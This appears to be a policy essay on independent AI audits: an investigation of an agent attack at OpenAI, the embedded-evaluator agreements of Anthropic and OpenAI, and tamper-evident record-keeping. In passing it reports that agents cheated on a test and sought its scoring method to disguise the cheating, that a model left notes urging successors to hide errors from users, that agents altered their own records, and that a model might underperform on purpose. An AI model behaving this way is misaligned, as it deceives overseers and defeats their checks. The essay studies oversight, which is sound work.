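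The results support part of this argument. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and mainly wanted to learn how it was scored, so that they could pass off their cheating as legitimate work. The agents had expected a check on how they got their answers, but OpenAI hadn't included that check in its version of the test. Many press reports had instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The investigators' report ran to 91 pages, against 37 for OpenAI's, and quoted the agents' reasoning. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents and examples of the agents' messages that its staff had already shown at a conference.

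Speed is another advantage. The team published 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The NTSB usually issues a short preliminary report within about a month, but often takes one to two years to finish the final one.

The case still sets a better precedent for access than for independence. OpenAI has shown that a company can provide complete transcripts with raw reasoning within weeks, so the next auditor can reasonably ask any developer for them. The people who wrote the conclusions can fairly be called independent, but the process that decided what they could examine and publish was much less so. Another developer can cite the case to justify choosing the dates, excluding its own safeguards and removing whatever it considers confidential.

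### METR's own standard for such investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a plan for investigating serious incidents. METR wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's account shows that the investigation at OpenAI matched only part of this plan.

| METR's plan | The investigation at OpenAI |
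|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The team could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Get complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, with some gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred | Out of scope |
| Ideally, remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes | Out of scope |
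| Find out whether agents would have done something worse | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the developer's fixes address the causes | Out of scope |
| Allow weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, plus time for writing |

Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones in the part of METR's plan about what happened. The questions covered almost none of the part about root causes. METR's plan allows for narrower investigations that establish basic facts quickly, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. The investigators call their answers preliminary.

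A fuller investigation would have to begin with access to the main model. Locking it away was a sensible precaution after the attack, and OpenAI says its own researchers had no access either, so outsiders were treated no worse than staff. But without the model, nobody can test whether it would attack again under slightly different conditions, or whether a proposed fix would have stopped it. OpenAI could let investigators run it on an isolated system with no internet connection, as long as it keeps a copy.

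## Talking to employees and publishing findings: the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

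An ordinary employee can read shared documents, follow colleagues' discussions on a messaging service and ask questions without getting permission first, but can't publish any of it. The pledges offered auditors this kind of access along with the freedom to speak publicly, which is an unusual combination. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes fairly close to the pledges. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced on 16 November, fall well short of what Altman promised, although they contain a few terms that other auditors should copy.

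### What the companies wanted

As recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what auditors could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the auditors work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

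The second restriction is reasonable if it applies to individuals. METR later signed with both companies, which it could not have done if the restriction applied to whole organisations. Having an employee watch the auditors would do more damage, because few people would criticise their employer in front of a colleague who was there to observe.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that auditors it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new auditors. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and auditors can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract already in use that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's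 consent.

By 8 October, Anthropic had become more open in at least some of the talks, although no law required it to make concessions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV:

- In the first tier, auditors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
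- In the third, they get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

METR is in the third tier. Its six staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

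Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to redact a few categories of information. CNA lists these as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture (a model's technical design). NDTV describes the same categories as off limits to METR's staff. Both descriptions could be true if Anthropic withholds this material where it can and requires METR to redact any it comes across anyway.

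Excluding customer data probably matters little to METR, but excluding details of the architecture could matter more. If a developer designed a model to reason more in internal numbers and less in words, the chain of thought would become less useful as evidence, and the reason would be an architectural detail. METR could say publicly that it disagreed with a redaction, but it might not be able to explain the problem.

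SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

A trial period for new auditors makes sense, since a company needs to know that they can keep secrets. But an auditor that wants promotion to a higher tier has a reason to soften its first report. Anthropic could reduce this incentive by publishing the criteria for promotion and limiting them to security and competence. It could also promise that a first-tier auditor may publish without approval after a fixed period, say six months, unless it has broken a security rule.

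### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI gives each auditor the access it thinks the task requires. This can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols on matters such as scoping, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

#### Apollo Research

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for what Apollo calls subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI has already published an apparent example. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers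 to assess AI safety*.

Apollo will test four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI's announcement. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

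These are good claims to audit because evidence could show that each is false. For the claim about training, Apollo will get much of the evidence an auditor needs, including relevant code and data, intermediate checkpoints it can query, and results of reinforcement learning runs with their rewards and any available reasoning. But OpenAI limits access to agreed models and periods, so if Apollo finds no evidence against the claim, that result will apply only to the training it examined.

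The claim about internal use is harder to support. In the first stage, OpenAI will provide its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Apollo will also need to search unflagged transcripts before it can say that models probably haven't attempted subversion.

#### METR

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run, read transcripts from training and testing, and examine the monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, and can change them as it learns more.

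This gives METR access to the kind of evidence that OpenAI had excluded from the Hugging Face investigation. An auditor with limited staff may also learn more from studying one run in depth than ten runs briefly. However, the findings may not apply to other runs, and a smaller run could have worse problems if it used different tasks or scoring rules.

In October, METR proposed that independent evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the November assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which METR helped stress-test in an earlier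 exercise.

#### Transluce

Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests of alignment. The researchers will have access to a handful of models with raw chains of thought, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see selected tests, a large number of transcripts and safety case documents, which set out a company's argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI must approve each team member. It pays for computing and equipment but not for Transluce's work.

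Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the auditor's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected the conclusions. This commitment to publish is one of the best terms in any of the agreements, because readers can usually see only what an auditor received.

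Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can go directly to the committee if it thinks the executives aren't dealing with a problem. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. However, the committee belongs to the same organisation as the executives, and the published terms don't oblige it to act or to publish anything.

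#### Goodfire

Goodfire will analyse models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

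### The terms side by side

The table leaves out Goodfire because its work is mostly a service to OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the scope** | METR controls its methods and conclusions on the company's models, practices and risk management | Agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI limited it to one training run; METR sets priorities within it | Agreed review of OpenAI's alignment tests; OpenAI decides on additions |
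| **Systems seen** | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Selected models, checkpoints, code, data, rewards and monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |
| **Contact with staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | No details reported | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
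| **Right to publish** | Without approval | Two reports, after possible redactions | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Own report, but no results about internal-only models |
| **Grounds for redaction** | Customer data, privileged information, some architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
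| **Duration** | No end date reported | Four months | No dates reported | Six weeks |
| **Team size** | Six | Six | Not reported | Not stated |

Transluce's final report can't appear before its pilot ends in mid-January 2027. Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March, although it plans a separate report on training incentives. For now, therefore, these agreements can be judged mostly by what they allow. The first reports will show how OpenAI uses its redaction rights.

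### Approved staff and internal messages

Apollo may speak only to employees on a list that OpenAI approves in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A worried engineer who isn't on the list therefore couldn't explain the problem to Apollo before OpenAI learned of the contact.

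A list can direct auditors to the people who know a system best and keep them away from staff who work on unrelated secrets. But the people who know the system best may also have built it and believe in it. A colleague who argued against it, or who changed teams after losing the argument, may be missing from the list even if nobody at OpenAI meant to hide anything. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. In her reading, only two of the four auditors seem to have a real right to talk to employees.

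She also points out that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. These messages are valuable to auditors because staff wrote them for colleagues as events happened. If a policy requires a safety review before each training run, a manager may sincerely say in an interview that the team follows it, even though a message from June reads "skip it this once, we're late". An auditor who can't read the messages might never know to ask about that training run.

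OpenAI has some reason to limit this access, because employees also use the service to discuss personal matters and plans for unrelated products. If staff knew that outsiders could read everything, they might move sensitive discussions to phone calls. A company could instead open the channels of teams within the audit's scope and let the auditor search them by date and keyword. Private messages could stay closed unless the auditor had evidence that they were relevant to the claim.

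OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It also said that auditors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI and Transluce haven't settled the details, but they intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which is some evidence for the promise of deeper access.

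The lack of standards is a weaker defence. Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier without a standard, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. Nobody needed a standard to know that an employee can message colleagues. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro reports that OpenAI describes the Accord as covering independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements may satisfy the Accord, which doesn't specify how such assessments should work, but they don't keep Altman's promise.

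### How Apollo's attestation rule works

Auditors learn a lot from talking to employees, but they can't always prove what they hear. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI therefore lets Apollo publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

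Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. (The example is invented.) Three things could happen:

- OpenAI checks and attests that the monitor was off. Apollo can publish the fact and its source.
- Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records. It no longer needs the attestation, although OpenAI could still ask to redact the evidence as confidential.
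- OpenAI declines to attest, and Apollo has no records for August. Apollo can't publish the engineer's statement. It might write: "We asked OpenAI to confirm a fact about its monitoring in August. OpenAI declined, so we can't conclude that the monitors would have detected subversion that month."

The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, since the engineer may have confused August with July or a test system with the real one. It also requires someone at OpenAI to take responsibility for an answer. If OpenAI attested to something false and Apollo published it, OpenAI could face much more serious consequences than for an engineer's casual mistake.

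But much depends on how precisely Apollo may describe a refusal. Readers know where to look if the description mentions monitoring in August, but they would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined to attest to some information". OpenAI could then refuse an awkward request with little consequence. An auditor negotiating a similar rule should insist on the right to state the subject, the period and the conclusion affected.

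Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If only three people on the approved list knew about the monitor, OpenAI could quickly guess who mentioned it. Apollo could protect the engineer by first asking for the complete monitoring records for the summer, or by asking OpenAI to attest to the status of every monitor in every month. Broad requests take the company longer to answer, but they reveal less about what the auditor has heard.

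### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees at OpenAI had a recent reason to worry about being identified. In early October, news emerged that the company had dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

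Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He says the company told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property and invited the company to raise its concerns directly with the three fired researchers.

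OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns, and said it generally keeps employment matters private. An earlier Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that.

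Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI's statement doesn't identify the information or the policy, and the researchers may not know, or may have left out, part of the case against them. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, including someone who also raises safety concerns. But because OpenAI refuses to give details, its other employees can't tell what they should avoid doing.

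The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI signed with METR about six weeks later, although on narrower terms than METR had proposed. The researchers also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because employees will judge the risk by the visible fact that three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with outside safety groups.

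Fear can greatly reduce what employees tell auditors. Suppose ten employees know about a failure, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an auditor. If they decide independently, the auditor has a 97% chance of hearing about it from at least one of them (1 − 0.7^10). The table shows how the auditor's chance changes if fear lowers each employee's probability to 5%, or if only two of the ten are on the approved list.

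| Chance that each employee speaks | Auditor can talk to all ten | Auditor can talk to two |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 51% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% |

The probabilities are invented, and real employees don't decide independently, because one dismissal can frighten a whole team. Still, an auditor learns very little from hearing no complaints in interviews with a few approved people at a company where employees are afraid to speak. The auditor should then rely more on records made before anyone knew about the audit. This would be difficult at OpenAI without access to internal messages.

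### Rules for publication and interviews

In October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI show what terms contracts need for such principles to work.

#### Narrow grounds for redaction

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded auditor learns is non-public, so this gives the auditor little protection. Apollo's agreement is better, since OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But a company's motive is difficult to prove, and many unfavourable facts are also confidential. An outsider can more easily check whether a passage contains customer data or a privileged document, so a short list of categories that can be redacted is more reliable.

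A contract could use both kinds of limit:

"The company may remove only customers' data, legally privileged text, technical details that would help a competitor copy a model, and details that would help someone steal or misuse one. It may not remove a conclusion about risk, the existence of an incident or a limit on the auditor's access."

If important evidence falls into one of these categories, the auditor should be able to publish a less detailed version of it. For example, the auditor could report that a design change had made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, without describing the change.

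#### A deadline

OpenAI has a right to see Transluce's report before publication, but Transluce's summary of the terms gives no time limit for this review. Without a limit, a company could keep commenting until the model was out of date. OpenAI sent comments on drafts of the Hugging Face report over a period of three weeks.

Two weeks would probably be enough for the company to review most reports. If it hasn't objected by then, the auditor should be free to publish. Security flaws may need longer, and security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The longer delay should apply to the instructions for exploiting the flaw but not to the auditor's overall conclusion.

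The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also needs an end date. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model, so an auditor working under Transluce's terms couldn't have published findings about that model. A company may want to keep a future product secret for a while, but some internal models never become products. The restriction could end when the company releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first, and it should never cover a serious incident.

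#### The right to describe what was removed

METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions, and it has assessed some before. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to mark where its own conclusions depended on non-public evidence.

Apollo and Transluce can also explain how redactions affected their conclusions. For such explanations to be useful, a contract should let the auditor state what type of material was removed, roughly how much, which conclusion it supported, the company's reason for removing it and whether the auditor agreed with that reason. An auditor might write: "At the company's request, we removed two paragraphs about monitoring during training. They contained our main evidence for the third conclusion. The company called them trade secrets, and we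 disagree."

A reader could then give the conclusion less weight, ask the company about it or look for other evidence. The company would also have a reason not to raise weak objections, since the auditor would publish each one.

#### Private interviews

The auditor should choose whom to interview from a full staff directory. The company could object to a name for a listed reason, such as work on an unrelated secret project, and the auditor could report how many times the company objected. Managers and company lawyers shouldn't attend the interviews, and the company shouldn't receive a list of who said what.

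Privacy is hard to protect when auditors interview only a few people. If an auditor interviews one member of a security team and then asks for the team's records, everyone can guess why. Interviewing most of the team, plus some people chosen at random, makes it harder to tell who said what. Auditors should also talk to former employees, who have less to fear, though they may still have confidentiality agreements or old grievances.

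Lawsuits can also make employees cautious, since they may reasonably wonder whether a court could obtain an auditor's notes. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement and said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The auditor should tell employees before the interview what it can and can't keep private, and avoid recording names it doesn't need.

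#### Protection from retaliation

Whistleblower laws may not cover an ordinary conversation with a private auditor, so the contract and the company's own policies should cover it. The company could tell all staff in writing that answering an auditor's questions in good faith, within the agreed scope, doesn't breach confidentiality. It could also give them a short list of what they still mustn't share, such as passwords, model weights and customers' data.

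Such a list would protect the company as well. Korbak says talking to METR was his job, while OpenAI says he broke clear policies. If the two sides had agreed in writing what he could tell METR, someone independent could now check his messages against it.

The protection also needs a procedure for dismissals. A company that wants to dismiss someone who has spoken to an auditor within the past year could be required to first give written reasons to a person outside management, who would check whether the contact influenced the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could appoint that person. The employee should receive the reasons and be able to respond. The auditor may not be entitled to see personnel files, but if a source loses their job during the audit and agrees to disclosure, the auditor should be able to report it.

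## Which evaluation records to keep, and how to keep them trustworthy

A published audit report gives the auditor's conclusions but usually little of the evidence. Someone who later doubts a finding, such as a regulator, a court or the next auditor, needs the rest. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be traceable and, where feasible, reproducible. The auditor therefore has to save the right records during the work, because many will be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

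### What belongs in the file

| Record | What to save |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | The exact checkpoint, standing instructions, filters, sampling settings, and limits on tokens, steps and time |
| Prompts and tools | Every task as the model received it, the version of each tool, and a copy of the test environment |
| Raw transcripts | Inputs, outputs, tool use and chains of thought from every run, including runs that crashed or that the auditor excluded |
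| Scoring | The code, the instructions to human or AI graders, and the score of each run |
| Scope agreement | Every version, with the exclusions and any attempts to widen the scope |
| Access | What the auditor requested, what it received and when, and the company's reasons for refusing the rest |
| Redactions | The full text, the published text, and the company's reason for each removal |
| Disagreements | Who disagreed with which conclusion, why, and how the team settled the matter |
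| Decisions | Who decided what, on which date and on what evidence |

Financial auditors have a good test of whether a file is complete. Under *AS 1215*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditors of listed American companies, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, found and concluded. The file must also show who did and reviewed the work, and when. An oral explanation alone isn't enough to prove work that the file doesn't show. AI auditors should adopt the same test, especially as people in this small field change jobs often and may not be around to explain their notes.

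The PCAOB also requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusions, and a team member who disagrees with a conclusion should record the disagreement in the file. This may matter even more for AI. Suppose one of five evaluators noted her suspicion that a model was underperforming on purpose, but the team couldn't prove it. If a better method of detecting this appears two years later, the next auditor can use her note to decide which transcripts to check first.

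The auditor must also record how it chose a sample. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who starts at invoice 452 and takes every 40th one. An AI auditor can save both the search it used to find transcripts and the random seed, a number that lets someone else draw the same sample.

### When a record is missing

Suppose an audit reports that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks. A year later, another team solves 20 with what the company calls the same model. If the first auditor didn't save the settings, nobody can tell whether the second team had a larger token budget, a looser filter or a different checkpoint, or was partly lucky. Nor can anyone tell from the two results whether the model became more dangerous.

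A reader who has the transcripts but not the scoring code can score the runs again, and might count 18 successes where the auditor counted 12. But the reader can't tell whether the auditor's software wrongly rejected six answers or the auditor deliberately applied a stricter rule. Scoring rules can change a result greatly, as they did in METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A missing record of access is harder to make up for. Suppose the report states that the auditor found no sign that training rewarded the model for hiding errors, but the company gave the auditor records of only seven of its ten training runs. A later reader who doesn't know this will assume that the conclusion covers all ten, and won't be able to correct the mistake by testing the model.

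### Proving that nobody has changed the files

Even a complete file is of little use in a dispute if one side can claim that the other edited it. Four techniques, each building on the one before, can largely settle such claims without making the records public.

#### A hash as a fingerprint

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but if you add a full stop, the hash begins with ef537f25.

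Anyone who wrote down a file's 64-character SHA-256 hash at the time of the audit can check years later whether the file has changed, without having kept a copy. This works because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

#### A tree of hashes

An audit may produce thousands of files, and a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree, gives them all a single fingerprint. The example below has four files. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, and "+" means that the auditor joins two hashes end to end before hashing the result.

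| Step | What the auditor hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcripts | 3f1a |
| 1 | Scoring code | 90c2 |
| 1 | Scope agreement | b77e |
| 1 | Access record | 05d4 |
| 2 | 3f1a + 90c2 | 6ac8 |
| 2 | b77e + 05d4 | e193 |
| 3 | 6ac8 + e193 | 4d20 |

The last hash, 4d20, is called the root. If someone later deletes an exclusion from the scope agreement, the agreement's hash will no longer be b77e, so the hash above it and the root will change too. An auditor who kept the whole tree can also find the altered file by following the mismatches down from the root.

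The tree also lets an auditor prove that one file belongs to the set without revealing the others. For the scope agreement, the auditor hands over the agreement and two hashes, 05d4 and 6ac8. The reader hashes the agreement to get b77e, joins it to 05d4 to get e193, then joins 6ac8 to that and should get 4d20. The reader would need only 11 extra hashes for 1,300 files and 20 for a million, because each step up the tree halves the number of hashes that remain.

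An auditor can apply the same method to parts of a file, for example by hashing each message in a transcript separately. The company can then later remove a message that contains a customer's address, and anyone can still confirm that the other messages match the original root. The hash of the removed message stays in place, so readers can see that a message is missing.

#### A trusted timestamp

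A root doesn't show when someone calculated it. An auditor could edit its transcripts in October, calculate a new root and claim that it dates from July. To prevent this, the auditor sends the root to an outside timestamping service as soon as the files are ready. The service, which never sees the files, adds the date and time and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

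A timestamp proves that the files existed by the time it records, but they could be older, and someone could have edited them before then. The proof also depends on the timestamping service being honest and keeping its signing key safe. An auditor can reduce this risk by using two unrelated services.

Hash functions can also become unsafe over time. In 2017, researchers produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function that many systems had relied on. Anyone who keeps an archive for ten years should therefore be ready to hash and timestamp it again with a newer function before the old one becomes unsafe.

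#### A public log

With a timestamp alone, a company could prepare several versions of a record, timestamp them all and later produce the most convenient one. A public log makes this much harder. People can add entries to it but can't remove them. Each entry contains a root, a date and a code number for the audit, while the files stay secret. If one audit has three entries for the same set of transcripts, a reader can see this and ask why.

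The log is itself a tree of hashes. Its operator regularly publishes a signed root for the whole log, and outsiders keep copies of these roots. If the operator deletes or changes an old entry, the new root will no longer be consistent with the copies. Web browsers already rely on logs like this to detect fraudulent security certificates for websites, so the method has worked on a very large scale.

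A hash can reveal the contents of a short, predictable file. If a file contains only "passed" or "failed", anyone with the hash can hash both words and see which one matches. The auditor should add a long random number to each file before hashing it, and keep that number secret with the file.

An auditor can also use the log to preregister a test without revealing it. The auditor publishes the hash of a file containing its questions and success criteria before the test, and the file itself afterwards, so the company can't train the model on the questions in the meantime.

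### What a hash cannot prove

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since it was first hashed, but not that the file was true or complete at that time. If a company carries out 500 test runs, deletes the 20 worst and hashes the other 480, every later check will succeed. Checks will also succeed if an AI agent falsified a transcript before it was hashed, which is a realistic concern because agents altered some of their own records in July 2026.

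The company's systems can send each message to separate storage that the agents can't change, and hash it within seconds. This leaves much less time for tampering than hashing the whole archive at the end of an audit.

The company can also log the start of each run before anyone knows the result. If the log contains 500 starts and the archive only 480 transcripts, the company has to explain the other 20. The company could still carry out unlogged runs on other machines, so the auditor should also check the log against the computing bill. These measures don't prove that the statements in a file are true, but the company can't later deny having made a timestamped attestation.

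### Repeating a test after the company withdraws the model

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and test conditions. Reproducing most AI tests also requires the same model, which companies often withdraw within a year or two.

A withdrawn model may remain available in some form. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to programmers. They could still prompt it, but could no longer test it with ChatGPT's own instructions and filters. When a company ends programmers' access as well, outsiders can't run the model unless the company lets them. If the company deletes the weights, even its own staff can't run it. Retraining the model would be very expensive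 and would probably produce a somewhat different one.

The old transcripts would still show what the model did. But an auditor couldn't use them to find out what it would have done with one sentence of the prompt removed, or to check with a new method whether it had recognised the test. A newer model can't replace the old one in these tests, because any difference in behaviour might come from the newer training.

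An auditor who repeats a test on the same weights can get different answers, because models usually generate text partly at random and computers differ slightly in how they round numbers. The auditor should therefore run the test many times and compare how often each result occurs. If the test used the live internet, the auditor may also need a saved copy of the websites involved.

#### What companies have promised

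In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to keep the weights of all the company's publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons include research on past models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The document doesn't mention audits, but keeping the weights would benefit auditors too.

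In the constitution it wrote for Claude, Anthropic later added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. A 2021 FTC settlement, for example, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' photos. Anthropic also extended its original promise in the constitution, saying it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

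Anthropic has promised to store old models, but it hasn't promised to let auditors use them. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to programmers on request. It hasn't committed to doing this for every model, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it runs.

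Rechecking an evaluation can require access to a model that has been retired. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report covered two models, including Claude Opus 4. Anthropic retired that model in mid-June 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. The weights should still exist, but anyone who wanted to recheck a finding about the model would probably need Anthropic's help to run it.

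The promise also doesn't clearly cover every model version auditors use. Earlier checkpoints and "helpful-only" versions may never reach customers or see much internal use, so Anthropic could delete them without breaking the promise. A contract should require the company to keep every version that supports a finding, along with its filters and instructions. The auditor should record a hash of the weights so a later team can confirm it received the same model.

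In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz said Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights went further than anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI doesn't appear to have matched it, so an auditor of OpenAI should ask for preservation in the contract. The problem is much smaller for downloadable models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, because an auditor can keep a copy.

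### Storage and confidentiality

Transcripts take up surprisingly little space. If each of the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation contained 5 million tokens, and each token took up 4 bytes (both figures are assumptions), the total would be:

1,300 × 5,000,000 × 4 bytes = 26 billion bytes, or about 26 gigabytes

Fifty thousand transcripts of about 20 megabytes each would take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, would need another two terabytes. A company can afford to store this much for decades, although running an old model is far more expensive than storing it.

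Activations are the exception. If a model produced 2 megabytes of them for each token, the activations for the same 1,300 transcripts would come to about 13 million gigabytes. It's better to keep the weights and the exact tokens, because an auditor can then run the tokens through the model to recalculate the activations it needs.

Confidentiality is the greater obstacle. The transcripts may contain customers' data, the model's raw reasoning and working attacks on other companies' systems. Each additional copy increases the risk of theft, so a developer has good reason to resist sending copies to several organisations.

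Hashes help here because the public can hold them while very few people hold the files. Whoever holds the archive can encrypt it and store the key elsewhere. The key then needs as much care as the files, since losing it would make them unreadable.

### How long to keep the records

The EU Code and the American rules for financial audits set minimum periods:

| Rule | Records | Minimum period | Start of the period |
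|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and results, and its safeguards | 10 years | When the company places the model on the market |
| EU Code, Measure 9.4 | Information about serious incidents | 5 years | The date of the record or the incident, whichever is later |
| PCAOB standard AS 1215 | The financial auditor's documentation | 7 years | When the auditor permits the use of its report |
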